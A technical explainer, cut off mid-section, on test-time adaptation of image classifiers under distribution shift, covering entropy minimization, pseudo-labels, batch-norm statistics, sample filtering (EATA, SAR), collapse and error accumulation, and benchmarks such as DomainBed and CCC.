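# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift, and when to stop adapting each layer

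## What is test-time adaptation, and how can a model learn without labels?

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that keep updating a trained model while it is in use, based only on the unlabeled data it receives. Normally, a neural network's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed after release. This works while new data resemble the training data, but accuracy falls when they don't. Test-time adaptation is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy without anyone supplying correct answers.

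The PACS image dataset, which illustrates the problem, contains pictures of seven kinds of thing, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trained classifiers on three of the styles and tested each on the fourth. The classifier tested on photos labeled 97.8% of them correctly, while the one tested on sketches labeled 79.1% correctly. A sketch of a horse has no color, no coat and usually no background, so a network that learned to rely on those cues has less information to use.

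### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often an input x and a label y occur together. It can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and the type of shift depends on which factor changes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists four types, two of which matter most here.

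Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't, meaning that the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input is the same. This happens when a driving model trained in clear weather is used in fog, or a model trained on photos is used on sketches. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) doesn't. An example is a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients and then used in a region where the disease is common. Most of the literature deals with covariate shift over a fixed set of classes. Real streams often mix the two, since consecutive frames from a car's camera tend to show the same few kinds of object, which changes p(y) as well.

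Covariate shift can harm a model even though the correct rule from image to label hasn't changed. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) explains that a model that had learned the correct rule everywhere would not suffer, but training data are scarce, and real models are accurate only near the examples they trained on.

### The setting

Test-time adaptation starts with a source model, the trained network before any adaptation. Unlabeled test inputs arrive in batches, and the model must make predictions for each batch as it arrives. The true labels never become available, and neither does the source data the model was trained on, so adaptation can use only the network and the test inputs. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that a developer may withhold the source data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and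 that reprocessing it during use may take too much computation.

This distinguishes test-time adaptation from related settings. Fine-tuning continues training on the new kind of data but needs labels for it. Domain adaptation doesn't need those labels, but it needs the original (source) data and the new (target) data together. Test-time training, the closest of the three, gives the network a second task during training, with labels that come from the data itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the original version, in which the network predicts which of four rotations has been applied to an image. At test time, the network continues training on this second task with incoming images, which also updates the layers that both tasks share. Test-time training therefore requires control over how the model was originally trained, while test-time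 adaptation, in the strict sense of Wang and colleagues, can start from any trained classifier.

Methods also differ on whether the model adapts to a batch before or after predicting its labels. Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, adapt before predicting. Wang and colleagues by default take their gradient step after predicting, which avoids a second pass through the network but only helps the next batch. Corrales and Ríos Insua defend adapting first, arguing that the inputs carry information about the shift and that answers can't leak into the update because it uses no labels.

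### Layers, gradient steps and batch normalization

A deep network is a sequence of layers. Each layer uses its own parameters to transform the numbers it receives from the layer before. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A block is a group of consecutive layers treated as one unit. ResNet-18, a small and very common image classifier, has four blocks.

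Training lowers a loss L, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. The gradient ∇L records, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Moving all the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore brings the loss down, and the learning rate η fixes how short. Adaptation uses the same machinery. With θ_0 as the source model's parameters, step i is

θ_i = θ_(i−1) + u_i, where u_i = −η ∇L(x_i; θ_(i−1)).

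Other optimizers compute u_i in a more elaborate way, but the sum has the same form. It also holds for each layer l separately, θ_(i,l) = θ_(i−1,l) + u_(i,l), so an update can be applied to some layers and not others. In ordinary training, the loss L compares the output with the true label, but at test time L can depend only on the input and the model itself. Test-time adaptation methods differ mostly in their choice of this loss.

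One kind of layer needs a closer look. Inside an image network, values travel in channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Batch normalization rescales every channel in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are measured from data, while the scale γ and offset β are parameters learned by gradient steps. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. After training, the source model uses fixed values estimated on the source data.

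Those fixed values no longer match the data after a shift. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training photos, but has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on sketches. The first step then turns a typical sketch value of 5 into (5 − 2)/1 = 3, three standard deviations above the training mean. The later layers rarely received values this large during training.

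### Recomputed statistics

The cheapest remedy has no loss at all. It throws away the stored μ and σ and measures them again on the test batch:

μ ← E[x], σ² ← E[(x − μ)²].

In the invented example, the typical value 5 now becomes 0, as it should. Two papers independently reached this idea for damaged images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) treats image damage as a change of domain and finds a significant gain from new statistics alone. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) also keeps the source statistics as a prior, which each test batch then revises. This is useful when a batch is too small to give a stable estimate. The method assumes that the batch is a representative sample of the data the model is processing, and a batch full of one class violates that assumption.

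### Entropy minimization

Tent, short for "test entropy", takes the new statistics and adds a gradient step. Its loss is the Shannon entropy of the prediction,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class and greatest when it is spread evenly. For five classes the maximum is log 5, about 1.61 with natural logarithms. A hesitant prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of about 1.42.

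On corrupted images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy. They use these measurements to justify pushing a model towards confidence. Corrales and Ríos Insua give a geometric explanation. If images of one class form a cluster in the network's internal representation, a decision boundary that cuts through the cluster produces uncertain predictions, so lowering entropy moves the boundary into the empty space between clusters. They add that this works only because the source model's boundary is already roughly right. Training with the same loss from random parameters would most likely not produce a useful model.

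Tent changes only γ and β in the normalization layers, less than 1% of all parameters. Wang and colleagues chose so few partly for speed and partly because the parameters are the only information about the source data still available, and changing all of them could destroy it. On a single image, the model can trivially reach zero entropy by putting all the probability on whichever class is already most likely. Sharing the same γ and β across a batch makes this harder, but still possible.

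### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is the model's own predicted class, used as if it were the true label. The loss is the usual one from supervised training with the guess in place of the answer:

L = −log p_ŷ, where ŷ is the class with the highest p_k.

Many versions apply it only to predictions above a confidence threshold.

Minimizing entropy and training on pseudo-labels both make predictions more confident, but they change the class scores differently. Suppose a gradient step could move the five class scores of the hesitant prediction above directly. With a pseudo-label, the step is proportional to (0.6, −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which raises the leading class and lowers all the others, the runner-up most. With entropy, it is proportional to about (0.20, 0.06, −0.09, −0.09, −0.09), so the runner-up still rises a little. If the runner-up is the correct class, the pseudo-label does more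 harm in that step. Both methods raise the leading class even when it is wrong, so mistakes can compound.

Wang and colleagues compared the three signals on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, two sets of damaged images with 10 and 100 classes. These are their error rates at the heaviest level of damage:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% |
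| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of Tent's improvement comes from the new statistics, which involve no learning in the usual sense. On CIFAR-10-C they account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points it gains. The conditions in that test were also favorable, because the images came in shuffled order and the model adapted to the test set before making its final predictions, which no live system can do. On ImageNet-C, a larger set, Wang and colleagues adapted batch by batch instead, and Tent cut the error from 49.9% with new statistics alone to 44.0%. But for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

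### SHOT: confident and diverse

Nothing in entropy minimization or pseudo-labeling prevents a model from confidently assigning every image to the same class. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, included a safeguard against this in their method, SHOT. It splits the network into a feature encoder g, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. The classifier stays frozen while the encoder adapts to produce features for the new images that resemble those the classifier was trained on.

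The loss has three parts. The first, L_ent, is the entropy of each prediction, averaged over the images. The second measures diversity:

L_div = Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k,

where p̂ is the average of all the predictions. This is the negative of an entropy, so lowering it spreads the average prediction over the classes. With five classes, a model that confidently answers "dog" every time scores L_ent = 0 and L_div = 0. One that is just as confident but divides its answers evenly scores L_ent = 0 and L_div = −log 5, about −1.61. The one-class solution no longer wins. The price is an assumption that the classes turn up about equally often, which label shift can break.

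The third part is a more careful kind of pseudo-label. Liang and colleagues worry about exactly the hesitant prediction used above, where the true class comes second and the first two losses may drive the model to full confidence in the wrong one. So they look at where the images lie relative to each other. For each class k they compute a centroid, the average feature vector weighted by the model's probabilities,

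c_k = Σ_x p_k(x) g(x) / Σ_x p_k(x),

and give each image the label of its nearest centroid. They then recompute the centroids from those labels and assign labels once more. An image that the classifier narrowly misjudges may still sit among its own kind. The full loss is

L = L_ent + L_div + w · (average of −log p_ŷ),

with ŷ now the centroid label and w a weight.

On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, SHOT raised the best published average accuracy from 67.6% to 71.8%. However, Liang and colleagues computed p̂ and the centroids over the whole target domain. On a stream, the system has to estimate them from a batch or from whatever it has stored, which makes both noisier.

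### Which models people adapt today

Niu and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report that researchers update normalization layers, text prompts, the inputs themselves, low-rank adapters (small add-on matrices beside frozen weights) and sometimes every parameter. The applications include image recognition, language, speech and robotics. For language models, they cite a method that trains on incoming prompts by next-token prediction, the same task the models were first trained on. They distinguish test-time adaptation from test-time scaling, in which a system uses more computation on a question, for instance by sampling many answers, but usually keeps no lasting change.

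Much recent work adapts vision-language models. CLIP, the most common, learned from 400 million image-text pairs to place matching images and texts close together. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of adapting such a model at test time. Episodic adaptation fits the model to one small batch at a time, to improve its predictions on that batch. Online adaptation carries changes forward through a stream of data, as Tent does. The losses are largely entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling, taken from earlier work on image classifiers with little change.

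Still, Niu and colleagues note that research on test-time adaptation has mainly used fairly light models, such as image classifiers, and Maharana and colleagues report that most continual methods are built for classification. The evidence on when adaptation helps comes largely from the image datasets described next.

### The test beds

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a software suite for the related problem of domain generalization, in which a model trains on several domains (styles, places or sources of data) and is then tested on a new one without further training. Their main finding was that empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is plain training on the pooled data, did as well as the specialized algorithms when they implemented it carefully. Papers on test-time adaptation kept the name, so a row marked "ERM" in their tables is the baseline, the source model without adaptation.

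Sahoo and colleagues use four of DomainBed's seven datasets and give their sizes. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) lists what shifts in each.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art, cartoon, sketch | style |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | source dataset |
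| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | four wildlife-camera sites | camera location |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real world | style |

The styles in Office-Home differ in more than technique. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the dataset's product pictures as showing objects with no background. VLCS contains only photographs, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 97.6% accuracy on its Caltech101 domain and 63.3% on LabelMe, so a shift that sounds mild can still be hard.

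The protocol trains a model on three of a dataset's domains and adapts it to the held-out fourth. Four datasets with four domains each give sixteen shifts, and the model starts afresh for each. Much of the starting model's accuracy comes from pretraining on large general image collections, and careless adaptation risks losing that benefit. According to *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch averages only 36.3% on PACS, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% by fine-tuning a pretrained model.

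The corruption benchmarks CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C artificially damage ordinary test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, fog and loss of contrast, each at five levels of severity. Researchers can test each type separately, restoring the source model in between. The standard continual protocol instead runs through all 15 in sequence, without restoring the model or signalling when the type changes. Each CIFAR set has 10,000 images per corruption, for a stream of 150,000, and ImageNet-C has 5,000 per corruption, for a stream of 75,000. Some studies repeat the whole sequence ten times. The continual protocol therefore tests whether a model stays accurate over many successive shifts, while DomainBed tests one large shift at a time.

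### Three measures

Experimenters withhold the labels from the model and use them to score it. Sahoo and colleagues report three quantities on DomainBed shifts. They split every domain 80/20 and let the model adapt on the 80% portion of the target domain.

*Accuracy during adaptation* is the share of correct predictions over the stream, each made with the model's current parameters. *Accuracy on held-out target data* is the accuracy of the final parameters, after the stream has ended, on the smaller part of the target domain, which the model has never seen. *Forgetting* is the loss of accuracy on source data, calculated as the source model's accuracy on held-out source images minus the adapted model's accuracy on the same images.

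The three measures can disagree. Accuracy during adaptation is averaged over the stream, so it can still be fairly good for a model that does well most of the time but fails near the end. The held-out score would reveal that failure because it is computed with the parameters from the end of the stream.

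## Why can adaptation make a model worse over time?

Entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling both strengthen the model's top prediction even when it is wrong. One such mistake can lead to more, even with only two classes.

### One step of entropy minimization

With two classes, say dog and horse, a classifier needs only one score, the logit z. The probability of dog is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the probability of horse is 1 − p, and the prediction is dog whenever z is positive. The entropy is

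H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p).

A gradient step moves z against this gradient, so with step size η

z ← z + η·z·p(1 − p).

Suppose the model gives a picture a 0.60 probability of being a dog. The logit is z = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, and a step with η = 1 adds 0.405 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.097 to it. This raises the logit to about 0.503 and the probability to about 0.62.

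This calculation doesn't use the true label, so the step has the same size and direction whether the picture shows a dog or a horse. It is a small improvement if the picture shows a dog and a mistake if it shows a horse. In supervised training with the usual loss and the same step size, the label "dog" would raise z to about 0.805, while the label "horse" would lower it to about −0.195 and flip the prediction.

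A second step on the same picture adds about 0.118, more than the first, because z has grown. The steps keep growing until p reaches about 0.82, then shrink as the model approaches certainty. Each step has the same sign as z, so it moves z away from zero and never across it. If each picture had its own adjustable logit, entropy minimization would raise the model's confidence without changing any predictions. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall only through weights that the pictures share.

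### How a wrong push reaches other images

Let the logit be z = w·x, where x is an image's list of features and w is a list of weights shared by all images. An entropy step on image a adds η·z_a·p_a(1 − p_a)·a to w. The logit of any other image b then changes by

Δz_b = η·z_a·p_a(1 − p_a)·(a·b),

where a·b measures how much the two images' features overlap.

Suppose that image a is a sketch of a horse that the model labels "dog" with probability 0.60. Image b is another horse, which the model only just labels correctly, with z_b = −0.05. Both feature lists have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8. The entropy step on a raises z_b by 0.097 × 0.8 ≈ 0.078, to about 0.028, so the model now labels both horses "dog". Entropy steps on b will then also push the model towards labelling the next horse "dog".

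If both pictures had shown dogs, the same arithmetic would have corrected the mistake on b. Whether adaptation helps or harms depends on which case is more common. That depends on how often the predictions are right and whether images with similar features belong to the same class.

Heavier shifts cause more wrong updates from the start. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how far each image's features lay from the classifier's weight vector for each class, after scaling both to length 1. They used ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise or snow. Misclassified images lay far from their true class's vector and much closer to the predicted class's, and the gap widened with more severe damage. Part of this is true by construction, since a classifier picks the class whose weight vector lines up best with the features. But the widening gap means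 that errors on badly damaged images are often far from the decision boundary, where a small correction wouldn't fix them. This explains why pseudo-labels are unreliable when adaptation starts, but not why accuracy can keep falling when the shift gets no worse.

### Error accumulation, collapse and forgetting

Three kinds of failure often occur together, but they call for different tests.

| Failure | What happens | How to observe it |
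|---|---|---|
| Error accumulation | Mistakes grow as the model keeps learning from its own wrong predictions | Return to the same test data later in the stream and compare the error rates |
| Collapse | The model assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes | Count the predictions for each class |
| Forgetting | Adaptation lowers accuracy on source data | Test the adapted model on held-out source images |

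*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) introduces a test for error accumulation that runs a model through a dataset's full sequence of corruptions 20 times. On CIFAR-10-C, the error of one adaptation method, RoTTA, rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, while the frozen source model stayed at 43.5%. Another method, RMT, started at 77.5% and finished at 75.8%. RMT did far worse than the frozen model throughout, but its errors didn't accumulate, so a high error rate alone isn't evidence of accumulation.

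Hoang and colleagues formally define collapse as the case where some set of classes keeps appearing in the data while the probability that the model predicts any of them goes to zero. Counting the model's predictions for each class can help detect this without labels, although a real change in the mix of classes can produce similar counts. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) use the word more loosely in *RDumb*, calling a model collapsed as soon as its accuracy falls below the unadapted model's, which can happen while it still predicts every class.

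In ordinary continual learning, a model forgets when it learns new labeled tasks and loses its skill at earlier ones. In test-time adaptation, as Maharana and colleagues point out, forgetting means losing abilities that the model's developers had checked before release. A model can forget without collapsing, for instance by getting better at sketches and worse at photos. This may do no visible harm if the inputs never return to the source domain.

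### Small batches, correlated labels and long streams

A gradient step averages the gradients from all the images in a batch. In a large, varied batch, some of the errors in those gradients cancel out, but a single image has no others to offset its error. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted a model to blurred images one at a time with DeYO, an entropy-based method. They ran it five times, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was nearly the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. This is a small experiment on one type of image corruption, but it shows that many different sets of weights can satisfy the loss about equally well, and that the loss can't be used to pick out the accurate ones.

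Shamsi and colleagues blame the instability at batch size one on the lack of batch statistics. That can't be the full explanation, because the networks they used for ImageNet-C have group or layer normalization, which computes μ and σ within each image. Noisy gradients from single images seem a more likely cause.

Correlated labels, where neighboring inputs tend to share a class, cause problems even in large batches. For example, a batch-normalized channel might have a value of 5 for dogs and 1 for everything else. If half the batch is dogs, the mean is 3, and subtracting it leaves dogs at +2 and the rest at −2. If the whole batch is dogs, the mean is 5 and every dog ends up at 0, so normalization has removed the signal that identified them. The model then makes its predictions from the remaining signal, and the gradient update is based on those predictions, with no other classes in the batch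 to balance it.

Hoang and colleagues tested methods on streams with correlated labels, and some failed immediately. On their first pass through CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA and EATA, two well-known continual methods, had error rates of 82.2% and 81.6%, nearly double the source model's 43.5%. RoTTA, which is designed for correlated streams, did well at first and declined only over repeated passes.

Small errors have more steps to build up over a long stream, and the decline can be sudden. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error rose from 63.6% on the first visit to 79.8% on the tenth, still just below the source model's 82.0%. By the thirteenth visit it was 99.4%. A test that stopped after ten visits would have shown TRIBE getting worse but still beating the source model.

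Adapting for a long time doesn't always make a model fail, though. Press and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, and its accuracy didn't collapse. They took this as a reason to test on datasets of ImageNet's size. Since Hoang and colleagues found failures on the same ten classes, the result also suggests that the order of the labels can matter more than the number of steps, although the two experiments used different methods.

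### The CCC benchmark

In a long version of the standard continual test on ImageNet-C, with 750,000 images at full severity, the adaptation method ETA averaged 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the frozen source model, and showed no sign of decline. Press and colleagues argued that such streams were too short to reveal slow failures. The corruptions also differ greatly in difficulty, so accuracy rises and falls for reasons unrelated to adaptation. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC) to fix both problems.

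CCC applies two corruptions to every image, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. A run might begin with motion blur alone. At each step, the generator either reduces the blur or increases a second corruption, such as Gaussian noise, until only noise remains. A third corruption then starts to replace the noise, and so on. The generator follows a path that keeps the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, close to a fixed target. To find these paths, Press and colleagues measured the frozen model's accuracy on 5,000 images under each combination of corruptions and severities, a total of more than 463 million corrupted images. Since difficulty stays roughly constant, a long decline in an adapting model's accuracy suggests that the adaptation itself is the cause.

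The benchmark has three difficulty levels, with target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%. Each level has three speeds of change and three orderings of the corruptions, which makes 27 runs. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the earlier test. At 64 images per batch, that is about 117,000 updates.

Press and colleagues tested recomputed statistics, Tent and six other methods that take gradient steps. RPL and CPL use modified pseudo-labels. SLR adds a term that favors even use of the classes. CoTTA learns from a slowly changing copy of the model. ETA filters out some samples, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights. These are the average accuracies over whole runs with a ResNet-50:

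| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-adaptation baseline | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| RPL | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| SLR | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| CPL | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

Of the seven methods with gradient steps, five fell below the baseline on CCC-Easy and six did on the other two levels. EATA was the exception, but only on this kind of network. With a ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, EATA averaged 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model. This is probably why the paper states in one place that all but one method fell below the baseline and in another that seven did.

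Every adaptive method in the table estimates μ and σ from the current batch. The version that only recomputes these statistics, without taking gradient steps, stayed above the baseline at all three levels, so the failures came from the gradient steps rather than the new statistics. Periodically resetting the weights was enough to beat every method in the table.

Later tests found the same decline elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA on CCC, where its error reached about 100% after some 40,000 steps, compared with 83% for the source model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the decline on datasets without artificial image damage, namely ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects, and DomainNet, which spans several visual styles. It also tests newer methods in which a slowly changing "teacher" copy of the model supplies the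 pseudo-labels, and these degraded too. The teacher averages the student's weights, which should smooth out brief errors, but errors that last long enough still change the average.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Accuracy usually rises before it falls, though one might expect it to fall from the start if wrong predictions simply reinforced themselves. On a set of held-out corruptions in the 2023 study, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen.

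Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, looked for the reason by first testing whether the early gains depend on predictions that are already right. They took ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise, removed the 45% that the source model classified correctly, and adapted the model with Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 points when they removed nothing. Even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

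This result is hard to explain if only correct predictions help the model and only wrong ones harm it. But although the model misclassified all the remaining images at the start, it may have begun to classify some of them correctly as it improved, and learned from those predictions.

Press and colleagues explain the gains through clustering. They recorded the network's embeddings (the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before the final classification) while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps. They used 16 broad classes to keep the analysis manageable. They measured how tightly the embeddings clustered, using the silhouette score, and how far the clusters lay from the average embeddings of the training classes, which they call shift distance.

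The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and after it had begun to fall. While accuracy was improving, the clusters stayed close to the training classes, and tighter clusters went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.70). Once accuracy began to fall, the clusters drifted away from those classes, and larger drift went with larger losses (a correlation of −0.79). The final layer, which Tent leaves frozen, is still fitted to embeddings like those from training, so tight clusters in the wrong place get the wrong labels even though they are easy to separate.

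Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each point to a cluster, moves the clusters to fit those assignments, and repeats. In entropy minimization, the model's predictions correspond to the assignments, and the weight update corresponds to moving the clusters. But standard expectation-maximization works on fixed data points, whereas here the embeddings also move at every step, and nothing keeps them near where they started. In a simulation with movable points, good starting positions for the cluster centers led to the right groups, while shifted ones eventually mixed the classes.

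The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. Falling accuracy might cause the embeddings to drift, or some third change in the network might cause both. In the 2023 study, Press and colleagues used a toy model in which the cause is known. They generated two classes of points in a plane, rotated them slightly and added noise mainly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. They then ran Tent on a classifier with one batch normalization layer and one linear layer. Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but rose and then fell with stronger noise.

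Entropy is low whenever points lie far from the decision boundary, whether the class difference or noise put them there. When the noise spreads the points more widely than the class difference does, the model can lower its entropy by relying on the noise. Before it reaches that state, it passes through settings that separate the classes well, which explains the temporary gain in accuracy. The toy model also predicted that the adapted weights would keep growing, and Press and colleagues saw this in a real ResNet-50. The growth became noticeable there only after accuracy had collapsed, so the size of the weights can't be used to detect the collapse early.

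### A Gaussian model of collapse

Hoang and colleagues take a different approach and analyze a classifier simple enough for proofs. The inputs are single numbers. Those in class 0 come from a normal distribution with mean μ_0, and those in class 1 from one with mean μ_1. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and picks the class that makes an input more likely. It starts with the correct values. After each batch, it moves the stored mean of a class towards the average of the inputs that it has just assigned to that class:

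new mean = (1 − α)·old mean + α·(average of the inputs assigned to the class).

To imitate a difficult stream, Hoang and colleagues deliberately relabel some class 1 inputs as class 0. Let ε_t be the share of class 1 inputs among all those labeled 0 at step t. These stray inputs pull the stored mean of class 0 towards μ_1. If D is the distance between the true means and d_t is the expected distance from the stored mean of class 0 to μ_1, then

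d_t − d_(t−1) ≤ α·p_0·(D − d_(t−1)/(1 − ε_t)),

where p_0 is the true share of class 0. The right-hand side is negative, which means that the stored mean must move closer to μ_1, whenever ε_t is greater than 1 − d_(t−1)/D.

At the start d = D, so any error pulls the mean in the wrong direction. Take μ_0 = 0, μ_1 = 2 and equally common classes, as in the paper's simulation. If ε stayed at 0.1, the inputs labeled 0 would average about 0.2, and the stored mean would settle there. A constant error rate therefore does limited damage, and collapse requires the error rate to keep rising. It can rise on its own because a displaced mean shifts the decision boundary, so more class 1 inputs are labeled 0. In the limit, every input is labeled 0 and ε equals the true share of class 1, here 0.5. The stored mean is then 1, the average of the whole dataset.

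In their simulation, Hoang and colleagues gave a classifier 6,000 points in batches of 10 and flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step. The error rate rose, and the two clusters merged into one. Without the flips, the same classifier remained accurate.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that there are two classes in a fixed proportion, the inputs are one-dimensional, the classifier starts out perfect, and the errors all go in one direction. The condition for collapse also assumes a sustained rise in ε, without proof that a real stream would produce one. A deep network has many classes and shares its weights between them, so these formulas can't predict when it will fail.

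The analysis predicts that classes will merge more easily when they lie close together, when updates are large and when the predictions contain more errors. On CIFAR-10-C, the collapsed RoTTA model broadly matched the first prediction. It labeled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles, and the classes that merged tended to be those whose features had been most similar in the source model. Hoang and colleagues based their method, PeTTA, on this analysis. It measures how far each class's features have drifted from their source values and adapts more cautiously as this distance grows. Over 20 visits to ImageNet-C, PeTTA's error fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, while RoTTA's rose from 68.3% to 99.6%.

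## Can filtering samples or holding weights near their start prevent the damage?

Test-time adaptation goes wrong when gradient steps based on wrong predictions add up. Choosing more carefully which samples contribute to each step can limit the damage, as can keeping the weights close to the source model. Both approaches let every adaptable layer keep changing throughout. They help a good deal, but in tests from 2026 several of these methods still performed worse than the frozen model under some conditions.

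### Dropping uncertain and repetitive samples

EATA uses Tent's entropy loss but leaves some samples out of the gradient step. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted noisy images by prediction entropy and adapted a ResNet-50 on different portions of them. Low-entropy images helped most, while adding images with very high entropy hurt accuracy, probably because uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients.

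EATA therefore gives each image x the weight

S(x) = exp(E_0 − H(x)) if H(x) < E_0, and 0 otherwise,

where H(x) is the entropy of the prediction and E_0 is 0.4 log C for C classes. With five classes, E_0 is about 0.64. The hesitant prediction used earlier, with an entropy of 1.42, gets a weight of zero. A prediction that gives one class 0.9 and the other four 0.025 each has an entropy of 0.46 and a weight of about 1.2.

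EATA also skips images that would teach the model little new. It keeps a running average m of its predictions,

m ← 0.1·(average prediction of the batch) + 0.9·m,

and drops an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and m reaches a threshold (0.4 for CIFAR-10, 0.05 for ImageNet). The aim was to save computation, since similar outputs produce similar gradients. The test should also work against collapse, because a model that starts to overuse one class will take fewer steps on images it assigns to that class.

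On ImageNet-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, Tent's error was 71.6%. The entropy threshold lowered it to 65.7%, and adding the redundancy test lowered it to 65.0%, so almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the entropy threshold. With both tests, the method computed gradients for only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

However, the weight depends only on confidence, so the 0.9 prediction above gets a weight of 1.2 whether it is right or wrong. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, checked the selected images against their true labels. On ImageNet-C, EATA adapted on 11.7% of the images, but only 7.0% of all images were both selected and correctly classified, so about 40% of the predictions that passed the filter were wrong. On Office-Home, just over half of the predictions that passed were wrong.

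### Large gradients and flat minima

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed SAR to address the unstable steps that remain after filtering. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, they first replaced batch normalization with group or layer normalization, which don't depend on the mix of images in a batch. This made adaptation more stable, but a ResNet-50 still collapsed under severe Gaussian noise. As it began to assign every image to one class, its gradients grew sharply and then fell almost to zero. Under milder noise, the gradients stayed in a stable range and the model didn't collapse.

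Dropping samples with large gradients or capping the gradients' size might prevent the damage, but the normal size differs between networks and types of shift, so a limit chosen for one may not suit another. When Niu and colleagues tried capping on one type of noise, tight limits gave little improvement over the frozen model and looser ones failed to prevent collapse. SAR instead filters samples with EATA's entropy threshold, because entropy always lies between 0 and log C. This removes some of the samples with large gradients, but it keeps confident predictions, which can also have large gradients.

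To make the model less sensitive to those, SAR looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely change the entropy. Each step has two parts:

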